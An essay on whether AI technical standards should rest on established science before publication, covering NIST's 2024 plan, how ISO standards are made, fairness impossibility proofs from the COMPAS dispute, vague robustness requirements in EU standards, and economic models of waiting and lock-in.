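# Scientific grounding and the timing of AI standards

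## The claim that standards should rest on science, and how standards are made

A technical standard is a document of shared rules, guidelines or characteristics that organisations use repeatedly and consistently. Standards set the proportions of A4 paper, the tests for children's car seats and the practices that keep factory food safe. Artificial intelligence (AI) also has standards, and lawmakers rely on them because AI laws and policies call for robust, fair or transparent systems but often don't specify how to check for these qualities.

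The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency, published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* in July 2024. In it, NIST argued that the more a standard rests on established science, the easier it is to use, and that a standard written ahead of the science may be useless, harmful or impossible to understand. It said research should fill gaps in knowledge first. Critics of waiting answer that AI changes within months and that companies' private practices will become entrenched while researchers are still working. Knowing how standards are made and why people follow them helps in judging between these positions.

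### What a standard is and who writes it

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2:2004, a vocabulary guide. Besides describing the content, it requires that people establish the document by consensus and that a recognised body approve it. A company's internal safety policy may be as detailed as any standard, but it meets neither condition. *Standards at a glance*, an introductory guide from the AI Standards Hub, a British programme, points out that standards of this kind are also voluntary.

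Standards bodies draft and approve these documents. The three main ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, reports that SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. The engineers' association IEEE and two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, also write AI standards. In the United States, private organisations do most of the standards work, and the government is one participant among many.

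Most of the people who take part in setting standards come from industry. One interviewee contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours. Consensus therefore means agreement among those who had the resources to attend, and it may not reflect the state of knowledge.

### From research to certificate

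Well before a committee meets, researchers carry out studies and pilot experiments to find out what is worth standardising. This pre-standardisation research supplies the definitions, methods and evidence that a later standard needs.

The formal procedure then consists of drafts and votes, which ISO describes in six stages. A proposal goes to the national bodies on the relevant committee for a three-month vote. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts, who act as individuals and not as national delegates, write working drafts until they agree. The committee then comments and votes on the result, repeating this until it reaches consensus. All ISO members then have three months to vote on a draft international standard. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than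 a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the text passes a final two-month yes-or-no ballot with the same thresholds, ISO publishes it.

The three fixed-length ballots alone take eight months. Roberts and Ziosi put the development time of an ISO standard at 18, 24 or 36 months. Standards bodies generally review a published standard at least once every five years, though AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need more frequent updates. The votes measure agreement, and none of the six stages tests the draft in use, so any evidence that a required practice works has to come from outside the procedure.

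After a standard is published, the next task is conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or organisation meets a standard or a law. The supplier (first party), the purchaser (second party) or an independent body (third party) can do the checking. According to guidance from ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the ISO and IEC drafting rules have a "neutrality principle", which requires the text of a standard to work for all three. ISO's *Conformity assessment* distinguishes testing, which determines a characteristic of a product, from certification, in which an independent body (not ISO itself) gives written assurance that the product or organisation meets specific requirements.

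Under these arrangements, "implementable" has a fairly strict meaning. A competent organisation must be able to tell what the standard requires, do it, and show that it has done it. Someone who did not help draft the standard must be able to reach the same conclusion about whether the organisation has complied, and for many AI properties this requires a test that does not yet exist.

### Why anyone follows a voluntary standard

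Some standards are self-enforcing. Railway companies have every reason to agree on a track gauge, because a train cannot run on track of the wrong gauge. Roberts and Ziosi observe that most AI standards instead aim to limit harm to other people, and that a company can ignore them and still have a working product. Companies therefore need an outside incentive to follow these standards.

Contracts can give companies a reason to follow a standard. In several industries, a few large buyers require their suppliers to be certified, and the suppliers comply. This works less well for general-purpose AI models, because their customers are spread across many sectors and no single buyer has as much influence over the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) notes that governments may also require a standard as a condition of purchase, and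 that courts may treat it as a reference for reasonable behaviour when deciding liability.

Law is the strongest pressure to follow a standard. A legislature can make a standard binding by writing it into a statute. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. In the European Union, harmonised standards are written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Companies that follow one can be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

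Without such pressure, uptake of AI standards appears low. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described adoption as the exception. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports the same but cites Roberts and Ziosi, so it is not independent evidence. No public dataset records who has adopted which standard.

### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard sets out how an organisation must work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the leading AI example. It requires an organisation to establish roles, risk processes and a cycle of continuous improvement covering each stage of AI development. A performance standard sets a required result and the test for whether it has been reached. ITU-T F.781.2 is close to this type. ITU describes it as specifying test protocols and evidence thresholds for AI-driven medical software.

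Process standards and performance standards depend on science in different ways. For a process standard, an auditor can confirm that a company has assigned responsibility for risk and keeps records of its decisions without being able to measure the risk of any AI system. Companies can therefore implement a process standard even when nobody knows whether it reduces harm. A performance standard, by contrast, needs a defined property, a method of measuring it and a level that counts as good enough.

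NIST prefers performance standards in principle, since they leave companies free to choose their means. But it accepts that process frameworks matter most where the measurements needed for performance standards are missing, as they usually are in AI. In June 2024 only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects, and 4 of the 33 in progress, focused on measurement. None dealt with measuring the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

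Some documents fall in between, explaining how to measure a risk without setting a limit. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, discusses them in *Role of Standards* (2024). Leaving out the limit helps a standard stay applicable as the technology changes. But governments, the public and users cannot assume that a company that complies has reduced its risks to an acceptable level. Someone else, usually a legislator or regulator, has to set the limit.

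### The argument for science first

NIST's argument runs in five steps:

1. Standards exist to promote safety, interoperability and competition, and they do so only if many organisations use them.
2. Most AI standards will be voluntary, so organisations will adopt the ones they find implementable and useful.
3. The more a standard rests on the underpinning science and on practical experience, the more implementable and useful it will be.
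4. A standard that tries to get ahead of the science and engineering may have weaker technical foundations, and "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".
5. Where a body of science exists, standards can therefore come sooner, and where it has gaps, new research should fill them.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is plausible, but the plan cites no study to support it. "Underpinning science" here means tested knowledge of what the terms mean, how to measure the property in question, and whether the required practice has the intended effect. The US federal standard for child car seats shows how detailed a standard can be when all of this knowledge is available. It runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the water temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its drafters could be so exact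 because engineers understand the relevant measures and tests well.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a version of the same claim about AI security. It argues, for example, that a standard on isolating model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief would want to copy) should specify encryption, access controls and network segmentation with measurable properties. A company could comply with an instruction to "adequately protect" the weights without becoming more secure.

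NIST names the three possible failures in a single sentence without defining them. They are distinct, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

A standard is **unhelpful** if following it changes little. One example is the instruction to "adequately protect" model weights. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains why AI standards tend towards such vague wording. AI capabilities shift every few months, and researchers keep finding new ways to attack systems in tests. Drafters must either revise specific requirements at that pace or fall back on phrases such as "state-of-the-art", which give users and auditors little guidance. On this account, standards are vague partly because AI changes so quickly, and more research before publication would not remove the vagueness for long.

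**A counterproductive standard** makes things worse when organisations follow it. The plan gives the example of a premature standard that impedes innovation and brings little or no benefit. A standard can also do harm by giving false reassurance. If buyers take a certificate as evidence of safety when nobody has tested for safety, they may drop checks they would otherwise have made. Showing that a standard is counterproductive requires comparing what happens with and without it.

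**An incoherent standard** cannot be followed as written, because its terms have no settled meaning or its requirements conflict. For example, the European Commission's request for AI standards calls for representative datasets. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether representativeness is a mathematical, legal or moral matter, and how the three could be aligned if it is all of them. Unlike the other two failures, incoherence can be detected by analysis alone, before anyone adopts the standard.

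Some incoherence comes from differences in values or law rather than missing science. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. One expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom because of its equality law. Measuring selection rates more precisely would not resolve that conflict. NIST's remedy therefore helps much more with gaps in knowledge than with disagreements about values or law.

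Most standards are voluntary, which also limits the damage a premature one can do. According to the plan, organisations would usually ignore a premature voluntary standard. They can't opt out of one that is required by law, so the case for getting the science right first is stronger for mandatory standards.

### Which topics counted as ready

To decide what should come first, NIST applied four criteria:

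- whether there is a well-defined and widely recognised need for an international standard;
- whether global involvement would substantially improve its speed, quality, relevance or adoption;
- whether timely delivery would significantly increase its impact, for example because other standards depend on it;
- whether the foundational science exists or can be developed.

Only the last of these is about science. The result was a list in three tiers.

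The top tier holds topics that are "urgently needed and ready for standardization". It covers terminology, measurement methods, the origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, transparency between developers and users, training data, and plans for responding to incidents. The word "ready" is generous, because a topic qualified if the science was strong on at least one of its parts. Several topics in this tier are mixed:

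| Topic in the top tier | Parts with a basis for a standard | Parts that need more study |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement methods | Cross-cutting methods, such as showing that a test measures what it is supposed to measure; tests for bias | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave); effects on people in realistic settings; how well safeguards work; which tests are most effective for some kinds of risk, such as risks to safety |
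| Origins of digital content | Recording a file's history in its metadata | Watermarking; detecting AI-generated content |
| Risk management | Existing frameworks and standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation should determine and apply its tolerance for risk |
| Transparency | Model cards, data cards and similar disclosures | Reports from users back to developers |
| Incident response | Work on what counts as an AI incident | How plans should deal with different kinds of incident |

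Even the entries in the middle column are somewhat hedged. Metadata recording, for example, "may be mature enough". The right-hand column contains much of what a regulator worried about dangerous AI would want first, including red-teaming and the question of which tests are most effective for risks to safety.

The middle tier is for topics that need more scientific work or maturity, and they are delayed for two different reasons. Researchers have explored ways to measure the energy use of AI models but have no standardised approach. Conformity assessment and shared test datasets are in the same tier because other work has to come first. Nobody can check conformity with a standard that does not exist, or settle on a test dataset before agreeing what to test.

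The bottom tier needs significant foundational work. The clearest case is explainability, which means showing how an AI system reaches its decisions and why it behaved as it did. Researchers have proposed many techniques but still lack evidence about how useful each one is, and for what. The tier also includes the arrangement of work between people and AI systems, and comparisons of how different AI chips perform.

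### What the agency conceded

NIST acknowledges in the plan that this sorting is rough. It applied its criteria "qualitatively", expected to revisit the results, and wrote that the field would benefit from further thinking on how to evaluate readiness rigorously, some of which it had already begun. But in July 2024 committees had no rigorous way to test whether a topic was ready, so it was unclear when a committee that decided to "wait for the science" could stop waiting.

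There is also little evidence on whether standards work. According to the plan, research on their effectiveness focuses mainly on specific examples. Its one example is an estimate that the agency's Advanced Encryption Standard had an economic impact of $250 billion over 20 years. This estimate indicates the value of one successful standard, but it cannot show whether standards with firmer foundations do better in general, because it does not compare that standard with weaker or earlier ones. Most standards bodies do not track what happens to a standard after publication. Some have counts of downloads and sales, but these are only rough measures of use.

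An appendix to the plan concedes that late standards fail too, which counts against the plan's main argument. A standard is useless once the technology has moved on, and it may never gain acceptance if dominant companies have already built their own infrastructure and market power. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues much more forcefully that standards and certification cannot be retrofitted once incompatible corporate practices are entrenched. Four months before the plan appeared, NTIA had called the shortage of agreed standards a barrier to checking AI systems at all and stressed the need for faster work.

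NIST's partial answer is to publish guidelines and technical reports in the meantime. Committees can produce these documents faster than standards, but the documents are less prescriptive and usually represent a weaker consensus. Roberts and Ziosi would instead have traditional standards bodies keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems, mostly through process and management standards, and have industry consortia and government AI safety institutes write detailed specifications for the newest systems. This proposal accounts for the slowness of committees, but it passes the timing problem to the consortia, which would then have to work with the immature science.

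### What became of the plan

The plan carried out an instruction in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Under the plan, the President was to receive a report on priority actions within 180 days. Executive Order 14148 revoked the earlier order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), a day or two before the 180 days ran out.

A second edition by Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025), again titled *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, appeared in April 2025, when the order was no longer in force. It has only minor editorial updates, and no later revision is known. Interest in measurement has continued under the new administration, and a NIST (2026) presentation lists support for the science of measuring and evaluating AI models among the agency's tasks. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are a newer case. The agency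 launched an initiative on standards for them in February 2026, and Schlenoff noted in a keynote for ANSI's Innovation Summit that no consensus standards for agents yet existed.

### The questions inside the claim

"Standards should rest on science" sounds like one proposition, but it bundles several, and some could be true while others are false.

- Do AI standards or laws contain requirements that nobody can meet or test as written?
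- If the science is incomplete, what does another year of waiting cost, and what does an early mistake cost once companies have built around it?
- Do current AI tests measure the properties they are named after, and do different laboratories get the same result from the same test?
- In older technologies, did standards do better when the research came first?
- What happens when a law fixes a date and the standards are not ready?
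- Do companies adopt well-grounded standards more readily than others, and do they then behave differently?
- Can a provisional document, published early and open to revision, avoid the costs of both haste and delay?

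## Requirements that cannot be met or tested, shown by proof and analysis

The clearest case of an incoherent requirement in AI concerns fairness. There are several reasonable definitions of when a prediction tool treats two groups fairly, and researchers have proved that almost no tool can satisfy all of them at once.

### The COMPAS dispute

The proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe answered that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of defendants rated high-risk reoffended in each.

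Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that Northpointe's and ProPublica's figures were both correct. Chouldechova also proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, any tool with the property Northpointe defended must make unequal errors of the kind ProPublica reported.

### The equation behind the conflict

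The proof uses four quantities, each worked out separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group for whom the outcome (here, reoffending) really occurs.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of those people whom the tool flags.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of the people the tool flags for whom the outcome occurs.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people the tool flags among those for whom the outcome does not occur.

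Take a group of N people. The outcome occurs for pN of them, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN. Precision then fixes the number of wrong flags, because each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 80% precision, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. The wrong flags therefore number TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome does not occur gives the false-positive rate:

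FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool that correctly flags at least one case. The base rate, precision and recall together determine the false-positive rate, so a developer cannot set it independently.

Suppose a tool has 80% recall and 80% precision in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
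|---|---|---|
| Outcome occurs | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% recall) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (80% precision) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Outcome does not occur | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false-positive rate is four times as high in group A entirely because the term p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. A better model would lower both rates, but the ratio would stay at four as long as recall and precision stayed equal across the groups.

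A standard that required equal recall, equal precision and equal false-positive rates would therefore be impossible for this tool to meet. A useful tool can meet all three requirements only if the base rates are equal or if precision is 100% in both groups, which makes both false-positive rates zero. (A tool that never makes a correct flag can also meet them, but it would be useless.) The second exception is often called perfect prediction, but that is slightly too strong for these three measures, since the tool may miss some people as long as it never flags anyone wrongly.

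In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If recall and precision had been equal for both groups, that difference alone would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

If a flag is a benefit, such as an invitation to a job interview, the tool in the table also fails a fourth measure, the four-fifths rule. It selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so group B's rate is 40% of group A's, well below the rule's 80% threshold, even though the tool's recall and precision are the same for both groups.

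### The same conflict in risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition is calibration in each group, so that the outcome should occur for 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3, for example. They also required the average score to be the same in both groups, both among people for whom the outcome occurs and among people for whom it does not.

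Call these two averages y and x. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people for whom the outcome occurs. Dividing by the size of the group gives py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to:

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

With the base rates in the table, this becomes x = 1 − y for group A and 4x = 1 − y for group B. Both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1, so the tool must give a score of 1 to everyone for whom the outcome occurs and 0 to everyone else. The same is true for any two unequal base rates. Here the exception really is perfect prediction, because calibration also covers people with low scores, where missed cases would show up.

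The proof holds for any scoring method, whether an algorithm or a panel of human judges.

### What a committee could give up

A committee that knew about these results could drop one of the equalities, but doing so would harm some people. Chouldechova calculated the harm for a simple sentencing rule in which a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If a high-risk rating added one year, non-reoffenders in group A would serve about 55 days more on average than those in group B.

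Other choices also have drawbacks. In the COMPAS data, equalising both precision and false-positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggested that letting precision differ may be better in at least some cases. One way is to use a different cut-off score for each group, which means treating two people with the same score differently.

A standard could also allow small differences between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their conditions require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but they did not work out how much room this leaves in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) worked this out for precision and the two error rates in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and used a solver to count the combinations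 that satisfy the equation in both groups. With no tolerance, solutions existed only where the base rates were equal. With a tolerance of five points on each measure, there were many solutions wherever the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the paper describes differences of 10 to 15 points as common.

This is a strong reply to anyone who takes the theorems to mean that fairness on several measures is hopeless, but the tolerance does not always help. In the worked example, where the base rates differ by 30 points, lowering group A's recall to 75% and raising its precision to 85% still leaves its false-positive rate at about 13%, eight points above group B's. If the tool had 95% precision and 80% recall in both groups, the false-positive rates would be about 4% and 1%, well within five points of each other. Group A's rate would still be four times group B's, so a tolerance in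 percentage points can make a requirement achievable while leaving the relative disparity unchanged.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met the tolerances without lowering precision. They often found them, but they found none when they compared rural and urban students on a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rates were 27% and 9%. The search used outcomes that were already known, so it did not show that a model could find a suitable selection from the information available beforehand.

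### How far the proofs reach into real standards

Where base rates differ, almost nobody can comply with a standard that requires exact equality on all three measures. This has been proven, so testing could not make it more certain. But the proofs cannot show that any committee has written such a standard, and the European documents on bias suggest a different problem.

The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's technical report on bias in AI systems, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), lists equalised odds (equal error rates), equality of opportunity (equal recall), demographic parity (equal selection rates) and predictive equality (equal false-positive rates). The list contains no contradiction, because a technical report does not impose requirements, but it leaves readers to choose among the metrics. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas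 such as hiring and healthcare, also leaves that choice open. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso et al., 2026) notes that neither the Act nor its 2026 amendment specifies how to measure bias.

A contradiction can then arise even though no one wrote it down. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring systems that combine components from several vendors. If each vendor optimises for a different fairness measure, the combined system may satisfy no coherent definition of fairness, even though each vendor's component passes a test.

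### Robustness "under any circumstances"

Fairness measures are precise enough to reveal conflicts between them, but requirements for robustness are often too vague to test. Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change. The AI Act calls for an appropriate level of robustness and for systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It gives no measures or thresholds and leaves the detail to harmonised standards.

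Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, examined what those standards would have to add. They begin with a technical report on neural networks that the European standards bodies have already adopted. The report describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances".

Taken literally, every system fails this definition, since no image classifier can maintain its performance on blank images. A tester also can't confirm that a system meets it, because a tester can try only a limited number of circumstances, and a system that passes in all of them might fail in the next one. In practice, the verdict would depend on which circumstances the tester happened to try.

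Tamponi and colleagues argue that a usable requirement has to specify two things. The first is which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what"). A video filter for children should have high precision in what it lets through, because blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. The operator of a shoplifter-detection system may instead prefer high recall and accept false alerts.

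The second question is "robustness to what", or which changes the system has to withstand. Some are deliberate manipulations, called adversarial attacks. Others occur naturally, such as blur, a new type of scanner or a different population of patients. Protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may matter little to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

Even similar systems can require different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, researchers used six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared AUROC before and after the change. AUROC measures how well a model ranks sick patients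 above healthy ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance.

Suppose two honest testers apply these two methods to the same chest X-ray tool, which has an AUROC of 0.95 at the hospital where its developers built it. Each tester accepts a drop of up to 0.05.

- The first tester uses X-rays from a hospital abroad. The score falls to 0.93, and the tester reports that the tool is robust.
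- The second tester makes small changes to the original X-rays, too slight for a radiologist to notice but designed to mislead the model. The score falls to 0.60, and the tester reports that the tool is not robust.

Neither tester made a mistake, and each would probably get the same result again. They disagree because the requirement did not say which changes count. The size of the acceptable drop also matters. If the first tester had allowed a drop of only 0.01, both testers would have failed the tool.

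### General and sector-specific layers

As a remedy, Tamponi and colleagues propose writing standards in layers. General standards would set shared terms and principles for all AI systems. Sector standards would list the changes that matter in each sector, trace their causes and guide the choice of tests. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, and companies could propose additions to it between formal revisions. In *Too broad to handle*, Gornet (2024) likewise argues that standards covering every sector have to stay at a high level, and that sector standards could set stricter requirements.

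This would have prevented the disagreement over the X-ray tool. A radiology standard could require both tests and specify the data, the attacks and the permitted drop in performance. But each sector would need its own drafting committee and experts, and standards bodies are already slow. The paper does not estimate the time and money this would take. It also calls for an "exhaustive" list of possible changes in each sector, but later says that identifying every risk is unrealistic. The repository would have to cover whatever the list missed, and companies' contributions to it would be informative, not binding.

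The European drafts partly address this problem. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft on accuracy and robustness combines high-level requirements for all AI systems with a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. This may help a company ask the right questions, but two companies could follow the method and still choose different tests unless a further document narrowed the options.

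### Three gaps that look alike

A requirement can be unusable because a fact, a specification or a value choice is missing. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, though people often describe them all as immature science. All three can affect a standard for the X-ray tool.

| What is missing | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | How much does performance fall on images from an unfamiliar scanner? | Researchers |
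| A specification | Which data, changes and performance measure must a tester use? | A drafting committee |
| A value choice | How many extra false alarms are acceptable to catch one more case of tuberculosis? | People with the authority to decide, such as legislators, regulators or judges |

NIST's advice to do the research first suits the problem of missing facts, which can be serious. Chouldechova's data recorded whether the authorities had caught a defendant reoffending, not whether the defendant had reoffended. The paper cites FBI statistics showing that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a fairness test on such records can mislead, whichever measure it uses.

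*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data to match base rates appeared to produce parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%. A standard based on the first result would have certified an improvement that was partly an artefact of the data.

Missing specifications are different because a committee can often write them with existing knowledge. Researchers already knew how to run both tests on the X-ray tool, and the testers would not have learned which one the standard meant by waiting for more science. But a committee still needs some facts, such as which changes occur in hospitals, before it can choose sensible tests.

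The fairness proofs belong mainly with the value choices, because the mathematics is complete but does not determine which equality to give up. This is an exception to NIST's claim that standards become easier to implement as the science beneath them matures. The proofs ruled out requiring all three equalities and left a harder decision about the remaining options. They also support a modest version of NIST's advice. A committee working before these results could have required all three equalities in good faith, and a page of algebra would have prevented the mistake. Checking requirements for contradictions this way takes far less time than a research programme.

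### Can a standard certify respect for rights?

In Europe the value choices have legal weight, because a company that follows a harmonised standard can gain a presumption of conformity. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that this arrangement suits product safety but not fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Whether someone has violated a right depends heavily on context, and a judge has to decide it, so a technical standard cannot certify in advance that a system complies.

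Their objection is strongest for thresholds. A safety standard can specify how long a door must resist fire, but a threshold for unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which they consider legally unacceptable. A company could also use it to claim its system was "fair enough". They conclude that a standard should not specify which definition of fairness applies to a given use, how much unfairness is tolerable, or how to trade fairness against performance.

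The choice of formula can hide such a decision even without a threshold. Gornet and Maxwell cite measures that NIST has studied for face recognition, some of which compare the best-served and worst-served groups while others use an average. Suppose one system has an error rate of 3% in each of four groups, and another has 1% in three groups and 9% in the fourth. Both average 3%, so a standard based on the average would rate them equally despite the second system's 9% error rate in one group.

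Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, add that the European standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle these questions themselves, and may never reach consensus if they seek it among groups with conflicting interests. In a draft decision of January 2025, the European Commission told them to gather expertise in fundamental rights. That would improve the committees' knowledge, but experts in human rights law have no more of a mandate than engineers to decide which errors society should accept. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC would go further and bar standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights in support of EU law.

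There is also a good case for setting numerical fairness criteria in standards. Developers have to choose a fairness measure before release, but courts usually rule after the harm has occurred. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) warns that without clear guidance AI systems may perpetuate existing biases, and proposes a standard framework of quantified fairness criteria. Public authorities have also set numerical thresholds before. Failing the four-fifths rule, for example, counts as evidence of adverse impact and prompts further scrutiny, but does not decide the case. Such a threshold avoids much of Gornet and Maxwell's objection, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof of fairness.

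Gornet and Maxwell think standards can still do plenty. A standard can define the available measures, make everyone calculate them the same way, and require companies to disclose the results. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, would keep conflicting measures side by side because each reflects a view of fairness that some people hold. They recommend defining acceptable ranges for the conflicts and documenting the values behind each measure.

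A standard like this could require a company to report recall, precision, false-positive rates and selection rates for every relevant group, name the measure it prioritized, and record who made that choice and why. An auditor could check each item without deciding whether the system was fair. Publishing all the measures would also make it harder for a company to show only the most flattering one.

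It is unclear whether the European standard on bias will do this. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page for the draft, says that it covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. This wording makes the standard easier to implement because companies decide for themselves which bias is unwanted. If the standard gains a presumption of conformity, it may also give legal weight to a value choice that no public authority has made.

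## Economic models and policy arguments about when to standardise

A committee with a coherent, testable requirement still has to decide when to publish it. If it publishes before there is enough evidence, companies may build around a mistake, but if it waits, they go without the standard and may build around something else. Economists have studied such choices for decades, mostly with factories and keyboards in mind, and their advice depends heavily on their assumptions.

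### The value of waiting

The textbook rule is to invest if the expected benefits exceed the costs. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), argue that this rule is incomplete because most investments are hard to reverse, so a firm that invests today gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance the option value of waiting, and a firm should count it as a cost of investing now.

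In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) gives the example of a project that is certain to pay $3.20. It costs $3 today, and next period it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing today earns 20 cents. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls to $2, which earns it $1.20, so waiting earns 60 cents on average. The firm should therefore wait, even though the project is already profitable. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) finds that it may be best to wait until benefits are twice the cost.

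NIST's advice to do the research first follows the same logic. Companies can't recover the money they spend complying with a standard if it turns out to be wrong. But waiting makes sense only if new information arrives in the meantime and the opportunity to standardise still exists afterwards.

Pindyck shows that when only doing the work will reveal a project's cost, it can make sense to start at once, even if the project looks unprofitable. In one example, a project pays $2.80 when finished. The first stage costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the job; otherwise a second stage costs $4. Finishing the project regardless would cost $3 on average, for an expected loss of 20 cents. If the firm instead stops whenever the first stage doesn't finish the job, it pays $1 for an even chance of $2.80, for an expected gain of 40 cents.

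Researchers can resolve some of the uncertainty about AI standards in a laboratory, such as whether two testers get the same result from the same test. Other uncertainty will mostly be resolved through use, such as whether companies read a requirement the same way and whether auditors can check it at a reasonable price. Pindyck mentions a middle course for construction projects, paying for an engineering study before deciding whether to build. Pre-standardisation research is the equivalent for standards. Neither research nor use will settle value choices, such as which fairness measure to give up, so waiting to make them has little option value.

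### Why a standard can be hard to replace

The option models assume that reversal is costly. This is partly because many technologies and standards become more useful as more people adopt them. W. Brian Arthur modelled this effect in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them benefit more from a technology the more people have already adopted it.

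Suppose the preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 1. Someone who prefers A will still choose it until B is more than 10 adopters ahead. Once one technology gets that far ahead by chance, everybody chooses it from then on. Arthur proved that this lock-in is certain to happen in the model, although nobody can predict which technology will win.

The winner may be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all adopters have the same tastes. The first adopter gets 10 units from A or 4 from B, and every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. Everyone therefore chooses A. After 50 adoptions, the payoff from A is 15, but the payoff from B would have been 19 if the same number of people had chosen it.

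Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) presents the best-known historical case. David argued that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that employers used. Retraining a typist also cost more than rearranging the keys on a machine. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak, because the wartime US Navy tests in its favour were poorly controlled and a 1956 government study found no advantage that would justify retraining. Their reply does not refute Arthur's mathematics, but it shows that proving lock-in requires evidence of a better alternative that people would have moved to, as well as a long-lived standard.

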